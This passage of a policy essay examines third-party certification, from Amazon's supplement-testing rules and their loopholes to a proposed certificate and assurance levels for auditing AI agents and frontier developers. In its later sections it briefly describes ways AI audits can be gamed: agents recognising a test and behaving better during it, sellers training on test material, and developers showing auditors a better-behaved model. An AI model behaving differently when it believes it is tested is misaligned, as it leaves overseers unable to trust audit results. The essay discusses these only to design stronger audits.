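- products for sexual enhancement, weight management, bodybuilding, sports nutrition or joint health contain no hidden drugs.

Amazon does not accept private audits, audits by the seller or its consultants, or ISO certificates as evidence about a factory. It also does not accept FDA inspections, although they are the only checks of the four that the seller neither chooses nor pays for.

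Amazon is applying its rules in stages, as it contacts sellers. In December 2025, it began extending the factory requirement to all supplement sellers, who have 90 days from Amazon's notice to start the process, according to NutraIngredients' *Amazon expands TIC cGMP requirement to all supplement products, plus fast-track option* (2025). By January 2026, it had seven approved verifiers. *Amazon's Third-Party Supplement Testing Mandate Explained*, by Quattrone, Boiani and Melanson, says that sellers send the samples to the verifiers. A dishonest seller could therefore pick a good bottle to send.

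Sellers whose products already have certain marks can use Amazon's Compliance Fast-Track programme, in which Amazon collects the certificate from the certifier. The six participating certifiers are BSCG, Clean Label Project, GRMA, INFORMED, NSF and USP. USP (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had joined, and said that products with its mark are "automatically recognized" as meeting Amazon's requirements. However, Quattrone and colleagues write that the programme does not appear to replace the testing that Amazon requires through its verifiers, and the American Herbal Products Association had a similar understanding about the five riskier categories. A weight-loss capsule with a mark might therefore still need a separate drug test.

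A retailer can't easily require one strict mark. USP's mark now covers some botanicals and probiotics, and USP says more than 160 supplements have earned it, but CVS alone stocked 1,400 products. A large retailer therefore has to accept several certifiers, or tests that don't lead to a mark, and makers can then look for the easiest option.

Separate rules for each retailer also cost money. Montemarano reports complaints that a test done for one retailer may not count at another, which is hardest on small companies. Elan Sudberg, the head of Alkemist Labs, objected that makers of unusual botanical products could no longer rely on the laboratory that knew them best. He had a stake in the matter because his own laboratory was not an approved verifier, but the trouble with testing creatine gummies showed that specialist knowledge matters.

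### What still gets through

In June 2026, the supplement manufacturer NOW bought 30 vitamin C gummy products on Amazon and tested them in-house and at Alkemist Labs. All five established brands passed, but 12 of the other 25 contained almost no vitamin C, as McEvoy (2026) reports in *Nearly Half of Vitamin C Gummies in NOW's Latest Testing Round*. Five brands that advertised at least 1,000 milligrams per gummy contained less than 2 milligrams.

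*NOW's testing of vitamin C gummies on Amazon returns 'deeply disappointing results'* (Sherman, 2026) reports that NOW picked the 25 brands because it suspected their labels, so the results don't show how common gummies without vitamin C are. They also don't show that a verifier approved one. Vitamin C is outside the five riskier categories, so Amazon may not have contacted these sellers yet, or may have asked them only for a factory certificate, which would not have revealed that the gummies lacked vitamin C. NOW's chief executive, Jim Emme, complained in December 2025 that the programme "seems to only work with the honest brands".

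Hidden drugs are a more serious test of the rules. Before Amazon introduced its rules, FDA bought 26 sexual-enhancement and weight-loss products on the site and found undeclared drugs in all of them. Several had an "Amazon Choice" or "#1 Best Seller" label, according to Nutritional Outlook's *FDA finds dangerous drugs in 45 male enhancement, weight-loss products sold online*.

The problem continued after April 2024. FDA's *2025 Recalls* lists a recall of male-enhancement supplements by Health Fixer on 29 April 2025. The company had sold them nationwide through Amazon, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Dietary supplements sold on Amazon recalled over undeclared, potentially harmful ingredients*. Amazon's policy called for drug screening in this category, but it is unclear whether a verifier had approved these products.

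On the day of that recall, Spicer (2025) published a more favourable report, *Third-Party 'Testing, Inspection and Certification' Cleaning Up Amazon Supplement Market*. In its summary, Spicer counts three related FDA warnings to Amazon or its supplement sellers since April 2024. That number is small, but it depends on how often the FDA checked.

Sellers may also be able to avoid a rule by selling a kind of product it doesn't cover. FDA's *Akkarco LLC Recalls Product Due to Possible Health Risk* concerns a honey for "energy support" that contained tadalafil, a prescription drug for erectile dysfunction. The honey was also sold on Amazon. FDA lists it as a food, so the supplement policy may not have covered it.

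Counterfeits are another gap, because a verifier examines samples from the seller and not the bottle a customer receives. Anyone who copies a bottle can also copy its certification mark. ConsumerLab's *Safely Buy Supplements Online* describes fake versions of several well-known brands that turned up on Amazon in 2023.

### Athletes and the armed forces

Athletes have an unusually strong reason to insist on a mark, because a contaminated powder can end their careers. Their drug tests can also reveal that a certifier approved a contaminated product.

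Many athletes take several supplements at once, which adds to the risk. Jagim and colleagues cite a study of young athletes in which 60% regularly took two or three at a time and nearly 15% took four or more. If each product had a 14.8% chance of containing a steroid or related compound, as in the international survey from 2001 and 2002, an athlete taking three would have a 38% chance of getting at least one contaminated product. Some of that contamination might be too slight to cause a positive test.

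Crawford and colleagues write that Major League Baseball also requires its athletes to use only third-party-certified products. Natural Medicines described a weaker policy in 2019, in which professional baseball and hockey clubs recommended only NSF Certified for Sport products. The rule may have changed, or it may be stricter about what clubs give players than about what players buy for themselves.

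Even so, many athletes do not consistently buy supplements with third-party seals. Crawford and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of athletes in which less than 40% said they did. One study covered college athletes, who may get less advice and fewer drug tests than professionals.

Members of the armed forces run a similar risk, but the shops on their bases may stock few certified products. Crawford and colleagues want a certification requirement designed for the military, and the Defense Department's supplement safety programme is working to make more certified products available on bases. Changing what the shops stock is probably more effective than giving more advice, because soldiers would not have to check every label.

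### Company and government purchasing

Business customers often send software suppliers a questionnaire about security, and suppliers can answer many of the questions with a SOC 2 report. A customer buying an AI agent can add a question about ISO 42001 or AIUC-1. If enough customers do this, a seller will need the certificate to stay in business, even though no law requires it.

A yes-or-no question encourages sellers to get any certificate that lets them answer yes. The Delve client who wanted a report quickly was under this pressure. The staff who read the answers may work in purchasing and never use the agent, so they may not notice if the certificate covers a different product.

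Governments can set similar conditions. Since 2011, the US programme FedRAMP has set common security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, and providers have generally hired accredited assessors to test their services. These assessments cover the security of the system an AI agent runs on, but not whether the agent makes good decisions.

In its April 2025 guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance. This is more work for agencies than asking for a certificate, but a seller cannot get around it by finding a lenient auditor.

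### The ElevenLabs policy

Insurers can also demand a certificate before they cover an AI agent. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, announced the first insurance policy tied to AIUC-1 certification. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for work such as sales and customer support. The certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

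The announcement left out most of what a customer would need to judge the cover. It referred to "leading insurers" without naming them, and gave no price, exclusions or maximum payment. It also did not specify whether a customer who lost money could claim directly from the insurers or would have to recover the money from ElevenLabs.

The policy's maximum payout matters because ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If the policy paid at most $1 million a year in total, that would be about 33 cents per agent. Customers also give these agents different instructions and tasks, and it is unclear how many of these combinations the simulations covered.

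Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said ElevenLabs was the first company to "prove this model works at scale". The policy shows that at least one insurer was willing to take on some of the risk, but it will take several years of claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

### When insurance disciplines a certifier

An insurer that loses money on badly tested products has a reason to demand better tests. UL, one of Amazon's approved verifiers, is a good precedent. It began in 1894 by testing electrical equipment with the support of fire insurers. Fires are hard to overlook, investigators can often find the cause, and fires are common enough for insurers to compare one kind of equipment with another. Losses from AI agents will not always be as easy to notice, as easy to trace or as common.

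An insurer has a financial reason to require better testing only for losses its policy covers. Suppose a policy for an AI refund agent covers mistaken payments but excludes privacy claims. The insurer has to pay if the agent refunds a fraudster, but it loses nothing if the agent leaks a stranger's address, so it has no financial reason to ask for a better privacy test. A payment limit has a similar effect on large losses. With a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays the same for a $2 million loss as for a $200 million one.

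Somebody also has to notice the loss and trace it to the agent. An agent that wrongly refuses $20 refunds to 1,000 people costs them $20,000 in total, but many will assume the refusal was correct. The insurer will hear about few of these cases, so they will hardly affect the price of the policy.

Finally, losses have to be frequent enough for the insurer to learn from them. Suppose it covers 1,000 certified agents for a year and expects 2% of them to cause a claim, or 20 claims. If the certifier became careless and the risk doubled, there would be about 40 claims, and the insurer would probably notice. But if the annual risk were one in 10,000 per agent, the insurer would have about a 90% chance of seeing no claims. If that risk doubled, the chance would still be 82%, so the insurer would learn almost nothing about the certifier from a year without claims.

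The calculation assumes that agents fail independently. But many agents may use the same model, so one flaw could cause hundreds of claims in a week after years without any. An insurer can prepare for this by testing agents itself or limiting how many it covers on one model, but it cannot rely on past claims to set the right price. Insurance is therefore a better check on routine payment errors than on rare catastrophes.

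### The cheapest acceptable badge

The main objection to requiring a badge is that sellers will buy the cheapest one the buyer accepts. The careless supplement maker would keep $220,000 a year if it improved its factory and paid a strict certifier, but $280,000 if it paid the same $20,000 fee to a lenient certifier that checked nothing. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits had this problem, since plants typically paid less than a proper audit cost.

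This is a good argument against accepting any badge, but a large buyer can make leniency less profitable. It can publish a list of acceptable certifiers and remove those whose certified products repeatedly fail tests. It can get reports directly from the certifier, as Amazon does, which makes forgery harder. It can also test products it selects itself.

In the supplement example, cheating saves the maker $60,000 a year, and losing its place at the retailer for a year costs it $300,000. To deter cheating, the retailer has to catch cheats more than 20% of the time. If one test reliably exposes a bad product, a retailer with 1,400 products would need to test just over 280 of them a year, chosen at random. If it banned cheats for five years, it would need to test only about 56, assuming the maker valued profits in later years as much as profits now.

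A company buying the refund agent can similarly test it before signing by sending it a few hundred fraudulent requests of its own, then repeat the test without warning during the contract. It can also require the seller to repay losses from forbidden payments. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, liability improved outcomes more than verification did.

A small company may lack the staff to run the tests and the bargaining power to get those terms. It could instead buy an agent that a larger customer already tests, provided it gets the same version and uses it for similar work.

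## What an AI certificate would have to state

A small company that cannot test a refund agent itself has to rely on someone else's certificate. The certificate is useful only if it is detailed enough for the company to tell whether the test result applies to the agent it is buying.

### A specimen certificate

The agent and all the figures below are invented. The right-hand column gives the failure that each field is meant to prevent.

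| Field | Specimen entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | RefundAgent 3.2; named model at medium effort; system prompt of 20 November 2026; payment tool limited to $200; hash of all settings | Selling a different version from the one tested, as with Llama 4 |
| Claim tested | Pays fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests and refuses fewer than 5% of valid ones | Vague claims such as "safe" |
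| Method and pass mark | New written requests, unseen by the seller, one attempt each; the whole 95% range must be below the limit | A pass on an easy or familiar test |
| Trials and error | Paid 18 of 3,000 fraudulent requests: 0.6% (range 0.4% to 0.9%). Refused 31 of 1,000 valid ones: 3.1% (range 2.1% to 4.4%) | A lucky result in a short test |
| Access given | Four weeks with the settings, prompt and payment logs; auditor took the model developer's word that the model had not changed | Buyers assuming that the auditor saw everything |
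| Who chose and paid the auditor | Seller chose; fixed fee of $30,000; 3% of the auditor's income; no other business or job offers | Hidden sponsorship, as with Evolv |
| Earlier failed attempts | Version 3.0 in September (2.4% of fraudulent requests paid); version 3.1 in October (1.3%) | Publishing only the best of many tests |
| Not tested | Phone calls, languages other than English, leaks of customer data | Buyers taking a fraud test as general approval |
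| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 | An old result that ignores new kinds of fraud |
| Events that void it | A new model, prompt, tool, safeguard or payment limit; more than 1% of fraudulent requests paid in a monthly check | A change to the agent the day after the test |
| Public register entry | Number, current status and full history, including failures | Forged certificates, and withdrawn ones still on display |

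The claim needs two rates because an agent that refused every refund would never pay a fraudster.

The number of trials matters as much as the score. If the agent had paid 3 of 500 fraudulent requests, its score would still be 0.6%, but the range would extend to about 1.7% and it would fail. The requests also have to differ. An auditor who wrote 30 messages and sent each one 100 times could truthfully report 3,000 trials, but would have learned little about how the agent handles any other message.

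The certificate should list earlier failures because a seller can keep retaking the test. An agent that really pays 1% of fraudulent requests has about a 2% chance of passing this test on a single attempt, but roughly a 20% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The register entry should therefore open when testing starts, so that any failure is recorded. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. A seller could still practise in private, but this would do less harm if the official test used new requests.

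An auditor can have broad access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. The certificate's access field is more useful if it lists what the auditor examined and what the auditor accepted without checking.

The payment field needs to state more than the fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for evaluators who work inside the companies that build the most capable models. Under these conditions, the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard, misses recent jobs, past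 consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A certificate could cover all of these with a few more lines. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may be lenient with a company in the hope of being invited back. This is harder for a certificate to cover, because evaluators may be unaware of that motive and so unable to disclose it.

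### Pass marks, grades and scores

The specimen gives both a pass and a score. A certifier could instead publish only one, or sort agents into grades, such as A for paying under 0.1% of fraudulent requests, B for 0.1% to 1%, and C for 1% to 5%.

| What the buyer sees | What the buyer learns | How a seller can game it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass | The agent met the minimum | Improve the agent until it barely passes, or lobby for an easier mark |
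| A grade | Roughly how good the agent is | Aim just past a boundary, or pick the certifier with the kindest boundaries |
| A score with its range | How good it is, and how sure the tester is | Train on similar requests, or use settings that suit the test |

Agents that pass the same test can differ greatly. Suppose a company receives 1,000 fraudulent requests a year for $100 each. An agent that pays 0.1% of them would cost the company $100 a year, and one that pays 0.9% would cost it $900, but both could pass. The seller of the second agent would also have little reason to improve it.

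Grades give that seller a reason to improve, but mainly if it is near a grade boundary. In Gujarat, many of the auditors' false pollution readings were just below the legal limit, and a certifier could expect a similar cluster just inside each grade. High grades also require long tests, since an A would take about 3,000 fraudulent requests with no payment made.

Scores are the most informative, but buyers can read too much into them. If a rival agent paid 24 of 3,000 fraudulent requests, its score would be 0.8%, a third worse than the specimen's 0.6%. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two equally good agents.

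Every published measure also tempts sellers to improve their score and neglect the product. Brundage and colleagues cite this tendency, known as Goodhart's law, as a central risk for AI audits. They want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission. Auditors could also hide marked items, called "canary" data, in the material so they could later detect whether a model had trained on it.

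A sensible approach is to give systems that meet the minimum a pass mark and list their scores, with ranges, in the register. Buyers in a hurry could use the mark, while those with more money at stake could compare the scores and ranges.

### Four levels of assurance

Grades can also describe the audit itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a frontier AI developer. Frontier AI here means models no more than about a year behind the best. The costs and dates are the proposal's rough estimates.

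| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells it | Already in January 2026 | Frontier AI in general, as a minimum |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas it sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
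| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Nobody yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a wholly new way around the checks | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody yet |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system, including versions with some safeguards switched off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. After three weeks, it might report finding no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and it would not find a second system that the company had not mentioned.

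An AAL-2 auditor relies more on its own evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that customers get the model it examined. These steps can expose careless work or a company that reported only favourable results, but not a well-hidden project.

At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision and follow major decisions as they are made, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company or country. It adds unannounced inspections, checks on the computer chips, and several audit teams that share no tools or staff. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest that it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

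The January estimate for AAL-2 looks roughly right. In October 2026, METR began to have staff-like access to Anthropic's internal tools, which suggests that developers can now provide at least some of what this level requires. AAL-3 by early 2027 seems optimistic, since it involves continuous monitoring of a whole company.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the developer. A company might submit its best-behaved model while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might also protect its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

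Auditors could conclude with great confidence, in an AAL-3 audit, that a company's safeguards are very poor, but readers could easily mistake the high level for a good result. Any published level should therefore appear next to the audit's conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could advertise "AAL-3 audited" after a bad report.

The refund agent's seller does not build frontier models, so the levels do not strictly apply to it. The specimen is closest to AAL-1, because the auditor spent four weeks on one product and accepted the model developer's statement on an important point without verifying it.

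### Certificates that lapse when something changes

An expiry date protects buyers only against slow changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the kinds of change that would require a new review. If one of those conditions stopped holding, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had completed a new review. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule. For example, an aviation company whose activities no longer meet the requirements has to apply to change its approval.

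If the refund agent's seller raised the payment limit from $200 to $1,000, the register would immediately show "under review". Customers would then know that the 0.6% result might no longer hold, since an agent that can send more money may attract more skilful fraud.

This is harder for AI than for aviation because developers change their products so often, and experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a review. A strict rule that voided the certificate after every edit could also do harm, because a seller might delay an urgent security fix to keep the certificate. The certifier could instead allow the fix at once and require a new test within, say, 14 days, with the register showing that the changed product has not yet been retested.

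### Who audits the auditors

A detailed certificate is of little use if the auditor made up the entries. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It would be a non-profit, partly so that it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff.

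They argue that AI auditing could fail in two opposite ways. Auditors bound by rigid standards may follow a checklist and miss the real danger, while flexible standards let developers shop for an auditor who will give the opinion they want. An oversight body could allow flexible methods and still catch lenient auditors by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. Repeat readings served much the same purpose in Gujarat.

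The body could itself fall under the industry's influence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving many of its board seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, funding it from several sources, and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members.

Some auditors are also asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai (2026) raises the question in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on a White House agreement about AI. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain if accreditation became compulsory, though that doesn't make the question a bad one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a single clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. This would weaken developers' influence over evaluators, but evaluators would then depend on the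 clearinghouse for accreditation and income, so its decisions would need outside review.

### Whether the audit asks the right question

A thorough audit can still examine the wrong thing. This particularly concerns the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has described eight factors that effective outside assessment requires. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

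Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. But their assurance levels measure how confident an auditor can be in an answer, while CDT's warnings are about who chose the audit's question and who benefits. An AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a hiring tool met a rule, even if that rule ignored most of the harm.

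The specimen has a mild form of this problem. The company buying the agent cares most about fraud, but a customer wrongly denied a refund also loses money and has no say in the certificate. The 5% limit on refused valid requests gives that customer some protection. Someone who represents customers should help set that limit, because the company might accept 20%.

Findings also have to lead to repairs. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT article, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The register could list each repair the auditor recommended and whether the seller had made it. A buyer could then require any missing repairs in its contract.

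### Objections to a detailed certificate

Many buyers will look only at the logo. People often read more into a narrow label than its criteria support, and eleven fields of small print will not prevent this. The certifier can at least put the claim in the mark, so that the seller displays "Paid under 1% of fraudulent requests, valid to 1 March 2027" rather than just "Certified". Purchasing software could also check the version and status against the register automatically. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment method needs evidence that people can use it and that it works. A certifier could gather some of this evidence by showing buyers the specimen and asking whether it covers phone calls. If most wrongly said yes, the design would need more work.

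Disclosure can also expose trade secrets, such as the seller's system prompt, or help criminals, who could reuse the 18 messages that fooled the agent. Neither the prompt nor the messages have to be public. The register can show a hash in place of the settings, and the count of 18 is enough to calculate the failure rate. For frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove.

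A certificate should disclose the failure rate, which was kept secret in Evolv's knife results. A certifier could keep the method of attack confidential but always publish how often it worked. This rule would not cover every case, because some of the evidence METR could not publish about Anthropic concerned the pace of research rather than attacks.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. A $300,000 AAL-1 audit would take 15% of a year's revenue from a company with $2 million in sales, but 0.03% from one with $1 billion. But most small companies build on another company's model, and one audit of that model could serve every company that builds on it. Each would then need to test only its own prompt, tools and safeguards. At 50 cents a trial, the specimen's 4,000 requests would cost $2,000, and the rest of the fee would mostly pay for the auditor's time.

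Shortening the test to save money can make good products fail. An agent that pays 0.2% of fraudulent requests on average would almost always pass a test with 3,000 of them. With 500, it could pass only by making no forbidden payments, which would happen about 37% of the time. A certifier that wants to help small sellers would do better to share the cost of writing the requests than to send fewer.

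Finally, any fixed standard may fall behind the models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting lasting goals but updating the methods. For the refund agent, the 1% limit could stay the same for years while the auditor wrote new fraudulent requests every quarter. The certificate would then name the edition of the test.

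Scores from different editions of the test would not be directly comparable, because a rise from 0.6% to 0.9% could mean either that the agent had got worse or that the fraud had become harder to detect. The auditor could find out which by also running some of the old requests each time. New requests would not help if the agent could recognise a test and behave better during it, so the specimen certificate also relies on monthly checks of real payments.
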